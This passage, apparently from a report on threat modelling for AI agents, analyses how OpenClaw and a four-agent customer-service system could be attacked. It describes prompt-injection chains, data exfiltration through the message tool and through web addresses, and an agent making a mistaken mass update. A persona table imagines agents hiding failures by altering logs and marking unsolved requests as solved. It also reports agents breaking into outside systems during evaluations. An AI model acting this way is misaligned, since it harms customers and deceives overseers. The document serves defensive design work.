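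The container works as intended, but it encloses only the shell and the file tools. OpenClaw's message tool runs in the gateway, outside the container, and the Telegram program that loads the image is also outside it. The data can therefore leave without using the container's network. An analyst could have predicted this from a diagram showing where each tool runs, so the second PASTA stage should record those locations.

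The container still matters, as the last row shows. Without it, the agent can use curl again, and the other two controls do not improve this score. The Docker setting in the study cuts all outside connections, so the developer would have to give the shell a separate route to the database, for instance through a socket file that the container shares with the host.

Manipulating the agent remains highly likely in every row because the agent has to read customers' mail. Blocking all the exits reduces the likelihood of the other objective to low. The lowest likelihood determines the result, which is 1 × 3 = 3.

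### Two exits that may still be open

The final score of 3 is probably too optimistic. The restriction on recipients stops the agent from writing to an unknown address, but the attacker in the study's scenario is a customer, and the agent's job includes replying to customers. If the list of permitted recipients includes him, the agent can send him everybody's records in an ordinary reply. Excluding customers from the list would prevent this, but the agent could then no longer answer support mail.

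The browser is another exit for stolen data. Van hamme and colleagues mention that it runs outside the container, so data can still leave through it after the container loses network access. An injected instruction could tell the agent to open a page on the attacker's server with the records in the web address, as the *Shadowleak* researchers did with ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Neither restricting recipients nor cleaning replies would prevent this, and Van hamme and colleagues do not explain what would. Under their scoring rule, one exit with a high likelihood is enough to return the score to 9.

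A control on the data would deal with both problems. When the agent answers a customer's email, the surrounding program could open the database with access to only that customer's records. PostgreSQL, the database in the study, supports this. The agent could then send the attacker only the attacker's own bookings, whichever channel it used. The program would have to get the customer's identity from the mail system, not the agent, and the working folder could no longer contain a password to the whole database.

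Separate trees can also hide a path from one outcome to another. One of the nine outcomes is that an attacker weakens the agent's security settings. If the agent can change the settings that clean its replies, an attacker could use one email to switch the cleaning off and a second to collect the data. The tree for stolen data would still show the exit as blocked. For each control in a tree, the analyst therefore has to check whether another outcome in the list would remove it.

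### A mistaken update

The next case has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a database command that selects bookings by age but omits the condition "unpaid". The command is valid, so the database cancels every old booking, including paid ones. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment program attempts refunds, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue.

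STRIDE analysts could file the result under tampering, but that category refers to unauthorised changes, and the agent had both instructions and permission to write to the database. PASTA's fourth stage uses reports of earlier attacks, which directs attention away from such a case. MATRA includes it because NIST's guide lists both accidents and adversaries as sources of threats. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that security professionals are concerned about agents like OpenClaw deleting users' files on their own.

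Van hamme and colleagues say that in a traditional system, harm on this scale would typically have required an attacker. This is too strong, since people have also forgotten to include conditions in database commands. The agent makes the mistake more dangerous because it runs the command immediately, without anyone reading it first.

Again, the model must write a wrong command and the command must change the data. The researchers rate the first as moderately likely and the second as highly likely, so the score is 2 × 3 = 6. A read-only role, a database account that can look up records but not alter them, reduces the second likelihood to low. The score falls to 1 × 3 = 3, although the model makes as many mistakes as before.

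With this role, the agent can no longer cancel any bookings, including the ones the developer wanted to cancel, and the score does not reflect this drawback. The study's alternative lets the agent keep the ability, but the program first runs the command provisionally, and a person must confirm it before the database makes the change final. If the developer expects about 40 cancellations and the program shows 2,300, he can stop it. He needs to see that number because the command itself looks plausible.

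A read-only role also might not stop an agent from writing if the password file in its folder still contains an account with write access. After a failed update, the agent might find that account and try again with it. The developer would have to remove the account from the file or block the agent's access to the folder.

The assessment could have covered accidents more fully. Its impact table marks accidental disclosure of the database as not applicable, but an agent that looks up bookings and answers support mail could send one customer's details to another by mistake, without any malicious instruction. The limit on which records the agent can read would prevent this, whereas cleaned links and a read-only role would not.

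### Different harms, different controls

The study's third case concerns the same database. A competitor puts an instruction on a web page that the developer asks the agent to read. The agent follows the instruction and runs a query that pairs every booking with every other booking. With 100,000 bookings, the query produces 100,000² = 10 billion rows, enough to bring the platform to a halt. The score is 9 by default and 3 after the developer limits how long a query may run, how many resources it may use and how many connections the agent may open.

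A read-only role would not stop the query, which only reads data. A time limit would not reliably prevent the mistaken update, which may take less than a second. The container prevents neither, because the agent needs access to the database for its work. A STRIDE analyst who wrote "tampering", "information disclosure" and "denial of service" beside the database would have found all three threats. The trees also show which control affects which threat, and this is more useful to the developer than the scores.

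### How much the scores depend on judgement

Nobody attacked an OpenClaw installation for the study. The effect of each control is the researchers' estimate, turned into a number by the lookup tables. Even the impact ratings, which should come from the owner, must come from the researchers, because the owner is fictional. Several scores change if an analyst makes a slightly different choice within the published rules:

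| Case | Published score | A different choice | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen data, exits blocked | 3 | The exits demand little skill | 6 |
| Overloaded database, queries limited | 3 | The query demands low or moderate skill | 6 |
| Mistaken update, default | 6 | The general lookup table applies | 9 |
| Mistaken update, default | 6 | The damage from an accident is moderate | 4 |
| Mistaken update, read-only role | 3 | The damage from an accident is moderate | 2 |

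The first two rows follow from how the table combines skill and controls. If the attacker can easily use a route, a strong control reduces its likelihood only to moderate. The researchers describe the customer's attack as needing a convincing message but no technical sophistication, which would make the skill low and the final score 6. A competitor of moderate ability gets a final score of 3 only if the overloading query demands high skill, but the query is just one line long.

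The mistaken update has a separate rule, stated only in the caption of its tree. The model's tendency to make the mistake sets an upper limit on the likelihood, whatever the controls. The general table would have combined "moderate" and "high" into "high". The researchers' impact matrix also rates accidental corruption of the database as moderate, but the score uses high because another of their rules gives each outcome its highest rating from any threat source. The accident therefore gets the rating for deliberate sabotage.

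A read-only role halves the risk from a mistaken update under either impact rating. The direction of the change is therefore more robust than the scores themselves, so the scores are better for comparing controls within one tree than for ranking trees against each other.

### What the maximum hides

Taking the highest likelihood among the routes ignores how many there are. Suppose three exits each work 30% of the time, independently. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, but the rule gives 30% because it counts only the best exit. Closing one exit lowers the true probability to 51%, and closing a second lowers it to 30%. The rule gives 30% throughout, so the developer's first two controls appear to have no effect.

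The container's score also stayed at 9, even though the container closed an exit. A manager who looks only at the score might reasonably conclude that the container is a waste of money and remove it.

Independence is the most pessimistic simple assumption here. A model that refuses to send the records by email will often refuse to send them with curl too. If the three exits always succeeded or failed together, the figure would be 30%, and the real one probably lies between that and the figure for independence. The attacker can raise it by injecting one instruction that tells the agent to try each exit in turn, and by sending another email the next day.

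Taking the lowest likelihood among the objectives, by contrast, overestimates the chance that all of them succeed. If two independent objectives each succeed half the time, both succeed 25% of the time, but the rule gives 50%. The two errors can partly cancel out. With an injection that works 50% of the time and the three exits above, the combined probability is 0.5 × 0.66, or about 33%, close to the rule's 30%. With an injection that works 90% of the time, the combined probability is about 59%, but the rule still gives 30%. The rule is therefore least reliable where injection is easy and there are many exits, as in OpenClaw.

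Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate routes interact. They advise analysts to consider the full attack surface, meaning all feasible routes together, as well as the easiest route. They give no formula for combining the routes, and the ratings "low", "moderate" and "high" can't be used in a calculation like the one above. A team could at least write the number of open routes beside each score. The container would then change the entry from "9, three exits" to "9, two exits", so the developer would see the improvement even though the score stayed the same.

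The researchers name further limits. A tree is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues he consults, although its structure makes it easy to see where a newly discovered technique belongs. MATRA does not cover privacy threats separately. The researchers have applied it to only one agent and expect that it may need extensions to handle several agents that pass messages to one another.

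They suggest using data from attack tests or operating logs to improve the likelihood ratings. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) describes an experimental design that could supply such data. The researchers send adversarial inputs to the agent, record what it does and estimate the probability that a security boundary fails. They calculate the risk both as an average over different language models and for the most vulnerable one. With such figures, a team could replace "high" with a measured rate for each exit, combine the rates properly and repeat the measurement when the developer switches models.

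## A customer-service system of four agents: how much each may do

OpenClaw is one agent with wide powers. A company can instead divide the work among several agents with narrow powers, which looks safer because no single agent can do much. Schneider's third scenario, a constructed case, shows how an attacker can still misuse such a system. The customer-service department in it runs four agents:

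- the *triage agent* reads customers' requests and decides where they go;
- the *knowledge agent* looks up information;
- the *transaction agent* makes changes to accounts;
- the *supervisor agent* coordinates the other three and may have more rights than they do.

Schneider leaves open what the attacker wants changed. Suppose he is a customer who wants to replace the email address on somebody else's account, so that the next password reset goes to him. The attack then runs as follows:

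1. He sends a support request about a late delivery, with a hidden instruction for the triage agent.
2. The triage agent sends the request to the knowledge agent and includes the instruction in its notes.
3. The knowledge agent looks up the delivery and passes its findings, with the notes, to the transaction agent.
4. The transaction agent treats the notes as an order that the other agents have already checked, and changes the address.
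5. The supervisor agent logs the change as legitimate, because every message followed the agreed protocol.

These agents are meant to route requests, look things up and change accounts, so a monitor that checks one agent at a time detects only normal work. To detect the attack, it would have to compare the last action with the original request and flag that a question about a delivery ended in a change to another customer's account.

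A reviewer who applies STRIDE only to the transaction agent would ask whether somebody could pose as the knowledge agent. The company can prevent that by having the agents sign their messages, but a signature would not stop this attack, because the knowledge agent really did send the message. An analyst who follows the customer's text from agent to agent would also find tampering at the triage agent and elevation of privilege at the transaction agent, since the attacker can now use that agent's rights.

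In an agency analysis of the same system, the analyst asks what each agent may read, decide, change and send without a person's approval, and therefore how much harm it could do, whatever instructions it receives. Three published tools help with this.

### OWASP's four factors

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies its list of agent threats to systems in which several agents coordinate. The guide highlights four factors. *Agentic Risk Factors*, a chapter of the MAESTRO playbook based on that guide, says these factors make existing threats more dangerous, harder to detect and more likely to spread.

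| Factor | Meaning | In the customer-service system |
|---|---|---|
| Nondeterminism | The same input can lead to different outputs | The transaction agent ignores the hidden instruction in a test and obeys it the next day |
| Autonomy | The agent acts without a person's approval for each step | Nobody sees the new address before it takes effect |
| Agent identity | Agents have their own identities, credentials and permissions | The account database sees the transaction agent's credentials, not the customer's |
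| Communication between agents | Agents exchange messages with other agents, tools and systems | The customer's text reaches an agent that he cannot contact himself |

The third row suggests the most direct repair, which is to include the user's identity in the request to the database. The database could then refuse a request from the attacker's login to change anybody else's account. The playbook warns of confused deputy attacks where the user's identity is not passed to the systems behind the agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts, because a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised.

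The fourth factor covers shared memory and document stores as well as messages. According to the playbook, agents that share either one have an implicit channel that bypasses the official protocols. A data flow diagram with arrows only between the agents would omit this channel.

The factors are reminders, and a team can't use them to judge whether its design is acceptable, because almost any useful agent has several of them. The OWASP guide also doesn't cover everything that can go wrong between agents. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) identifies gaps including unsafe delegation, covert coordination, and reasoning that breaks down between an agent that plans and one that carries out the plan.

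### The lethal trifecta

A simpler yes-or-no test is whether an agent has all three parts of the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) counts any text or image that an attacker could get in front of the model as untrusted.

One tool can supply all three parts of the trifecta. Willison's example is the MCP server for GitHub, a service where programmers store code. An agent using this server could read public bug reports, which anybody can write. It could also open private code and publish proposed changes containing that code.

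Vendors promptly fixed almost all the flaws of this kind that Willison lists, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. A company that assembles its own system from several agents and tools has to find and block these routes itself. Willison considers filters a poor substitute because detecting 95% of attacks is not good enough in web security.

Later evidence supports Willison. His *New prompt injection papers* (2025) discusses a study in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, adapting their attacks as they went. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. These results weaken the case for Schneider's first control in the four-agent system, which is for each agent to clean and validate the messages it receives. It may catch careless attackers,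 but the company should not rely on it.

The trifecta test also misses the central step of this case, changing the address on an account. The change itself steals no data, even if the attacker later uses the new address to steal some. Willison acknowledges that his test covers only data theft.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, covers such changes as well. It builds on the trifecta and on a similarly named rule for Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Chrome. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

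- **A**: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B**: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C**: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three in one session, the agent should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developers need another reliable way to validate them.

Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant reads the web and can access the user's private details (A and B), so it needs the user's approval before it books or pays, and it opens only web addresses from trusted sources. A research assistant reads the web and sends requests to any site (A and C), so it runs in an isolated browser without the user's logins. An internal coding agent can access and change production systems (B and C), so it reads only data whose authors the company trusts.

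An agent may also switch pairs during a session. For instance, it could start on the open web with A and C, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The aim is to stop an attack from completing the chain from A through B to C.

The rule allows A and C together, which can still be unsafe. Willison liked the rule at first but later objected that Meta's diagram marked this pair as safe. Even if an agent sees nothing private, untrusted text can lead it to make harmful changes. For example, a triage agent that may close tickets could obey an email telling it to close every open complaint. Meta calls the rule a supplement to principles such as least privilege (giving each program only the rights its task requires). The rule is meant to limit the most serious consequences of prompt injection and does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions.

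### Applying the rule twice

A team that checks the four agents one by one gets a reassuring result:

| Unit | A: untrusted input | B: sensitive access | C: change or send | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | yes | no | no | passes |
| Knowledge agent | no | yes | no | passes |
| Transaction agent | no | yes | yes | passes |
| Supervisor agent | no | yes | yes | passes |
| All four together | yes | yes | yes | fails |

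The transaction agent has property B as well as C because the account system is itself sensitive, but each agent may have two properties. Together, the agents have all three properties, and the attack uses them in order.

The "no" for the transaction agent in column A is a mistake. It would be right only if messages from other agents were trustworthy, but the notes this agent receives contain a stranger's text. If the analyst trusts each message only as much as its least trustworthy source, the transaction agent has all three properties by itself. The analyst then reaches the same verdict as by examining the whole system, and also sees which agent needs the control.

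Meta's wording makes the mistake easy because it lets an agent that needs all three properties start a new session, which Meta defines by a fresh context window. Every agent in this system has its own context, so a team could claim that each handover begins a new session. But a fresh context protects the company only if nobody copies the attacker's text into it, and the triage agent copies that text into the next agent's context.

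*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) formalises this problem. It calls a property compositional if a system has it whenever every agent in the system has it. Safety is not compositional, because two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe system. The result establishes that such pairs exist but does not show that they are common. Even if all four agents pass review, then, the system cannot be judged safe unless somebody also examines the connections between them.

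### Where the system ends

The useful unit for this rule is everything an attacker's text can reach from one entry point. Choosing too large a unit is also an error. A company as a whole always reads outside text, holds private data and sends things out, so applying the rule to the whole company would forbid every agent in it.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a practical way to find that unit. It defines a multi-agent system as one in which agents can affect what other agents do or know, and notes that every link needs a shared medium, such as a network, a protocol or a file system. The analyst can therefore list the media and the agents that use each one. Copies of the same agent count separately. If two copies of the knowledge agent share a store of notes, an instruction that an attacker gives one copy on Monday can affect a customer who uses the other on Tuesday.

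The company can also make the unit smaller. Schneider recommends separate trust domains, so that the triage agent cannot directly instruct the transaction agent. But in his scenario the instruction travels through the knowledge agent, so blocking the direct link would not stop the attack.

Blocking the text itself would work better. The surrounding program could take the customer's account number from his login and let the triage agent choose only one of, say, eight request types. If the customer asks to change his address, the program can check the new address and write it to the database without showing it to the transaction agent. The attacker might still get the triage agent to choose the wrong type, but he could not name another account or send the transaction agent text of his own. The knowledge agent would also have to hand over its findings in fixed fields, or the text would get through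 that way. The transaction agent would then really have only B and C.

Such a design also determines whose authorisation an action needs. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, distinguishes "all-of" authority, where every party concerned must have authorised the action, from "any-of" authority, where one party's authorisation is enough. It makes all-of the default and requires designers to declare any exception. In Schneider's case, the transaction agent in effect applied any-of, because it acted on a message from another agent alone. Under all-of, a new address would need authorisation from both the company and the account holder, and the attacker could not supply the account holder's.

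No general standard yet covers such handovers. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists authority, budget, constraints, provenance, accountability and revocation as candidates for what must stay attached to a task when one agent delegates it to another, but leaves the question open. Until there is an agreed answer, each team has to decide which of these the program passes along and how it enforces them.

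### The agent as an adversary

Teams can find limits like these more easily if they imagine each agent working against them. In 2014, Jane Cleland-Huang described a technique called persona non grata, in which designers profile an unwanted user as carefully as they would a typical one. Schneider adapts it to cover every agent in the system. The team records what each agent can touch, what privileges it has and which trust boundaries it sits on. The team then considers that an attacker might hijack the agent or that the agent might cause harm on its own.

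For the customer-service system, the result might begin like this:

| Agent | Hijacked by a customer | Acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Adds the attacker's instruction to its notes | Marks difficult requests as solved to shorten the queue |
| Knowledge | Puts another customer's records in its findings | Searches personnel files because they might help |
| Transaction | Changes the wrong account | Grants refunds to raise satisfaction scores |
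| Supervisor | Approves an exception because a forwarded message asks for it | Alters the log to hide a failed task |

Schneider then has the team write each threat as a short story with a persona, a goal and an impact, and the goal becomes the root of an attack tree. This keeps the root specific, whereas a vague root such as "the attacker compromises the agent" would lead to a vague tree. He thinks a story without a plausible persona usually describes a worry rather than a threat.

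He thinks hijacking is the possibility teams tend to forget. The transaction agent in his scenario followed another agent's instructions and never went rogue itself. The Cloud Security Alliance describes compromised agents as "embedded insider threats" with legitimate credentials. Its MAESTRO v2.0 expands the framework from seven layers to ten and has cross-cutting layers such as identity management and monitoring.

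The risks in the table's two columns need partly different controls. A filter for injected text helps only with the first column. The Rule of Two does not help much with the second, because an agent with only B and C satisfies the rule and can still grant refunds repeatedly. A limit on what the agent can do, such as a cap on refunds, helps with both.

Incidents in 2026 showed that what the second column describes can happen in practice. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured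 evaluations.

### What the limits cost

Developers give agents these powers because they are useful, so every limit prevents some useful work. If the transaction agent can change only the logged-in customer's account, it cannot help a woman who manages her elderly father's account. If the triage agent has only eight request types, some complaints will fit none of them. Meta concedes that some of the most wanted uses will be hard to fit into its rule, such as agents that work in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

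Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating the tools of Claude Code, its programming agent, as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Auto mode instead uses a classifier to decide which actions the agent may take without asking the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, business customers that adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program.

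That figure suggests that constant approval slows people down, but it is weak evidence of how much. The customers who adopted auto mode may have been more productive to begin with, more pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful software, and Anthropic sells the product. The figure also measures only how asking for approval affects productivity, not how taking away one of Meta's three properties would. That effect probably varies a great deal between tasks.

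The customer-service department can reduce approvals and waiting by deciding for each session whether to include the transaction agent. If most requests are questions, it can handle those in sessions without that agent. The answers still leave the company, so in those sessions the knowledge agent should be able to read only the records of the customer who asked. Suppose the department gets 1,000 requests a day and 50 require a change to an account. A person then has to approve 50 actions, and the other 950 requests go through without waiting for approval.

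### When reviewers tire

Meta's rule and Schneider's scenario both fall back on human approval, which becomes less reliable with repeated use. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that approval can become habitual. Most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the rate alone is not evidence of carelessness.

An Anthropic test reported by Hyrax shows this more directly. Testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did not get worse over time. Testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files, and a fair comparison must also count the harmless commands that each would block. Even so, a check that misses about 95% of dangerous commands late in a session offers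 little protection.

Adding a reviewer behind the classifier would not help much at these rates. The classifier let 116 commands through. If a reviewer caught 13.6% of those, about 100 would remain, so the share getting through would fall only from 11% to 9.5%. An attacker may also be able to time a malicious request for when the reviewer is overloaded. *Threat Taxonomy*, another chapter of the MAESTRO playbook, lists overwhelming human reviewers as a threat, and a customer can easily send a hundred ordinary requests before the malicious one.

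Schneider proposes increasing scrutiny automatically when reviewers approve more than 95% of requests, but this threshold is a poor measure of attention. If one request in a thousand is malicious, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and triggers the extra scrutiny every day. The department would learn more by occasionally adding a fake malicious request to the queue and recording whether the reviewer stops it.

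The information shown to the reviewer probably matters too. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of its proposed plans, compared with about 3% of individual prompts. Many of those rejections may be about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they suggest that people do read plans. This supports Schneider's advice to show the reviewer the full chain of reasoning behind a sensitive change. In the four-agent case, the screen should show the customer's original question about a delivery beside the proposed change to somebody else's account. The program should take both from its own records, since a summary by the supervisor agent could repeat the attacker's version.

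Microsoft advises teams to require human approval for high-risk or irreversible actions, and to decide early what the system must never do. The department can reduce the number of approvals it needs by prohibiting some actions outright. For example, the program could refuse any password reset on the day an account's email address changes, and send the old address a notice with a link to cancel the change. The account holder, who gets such a notice perhaps once in several years, is more likely to read it than an employee is to read the fiftieth approval request of the day.
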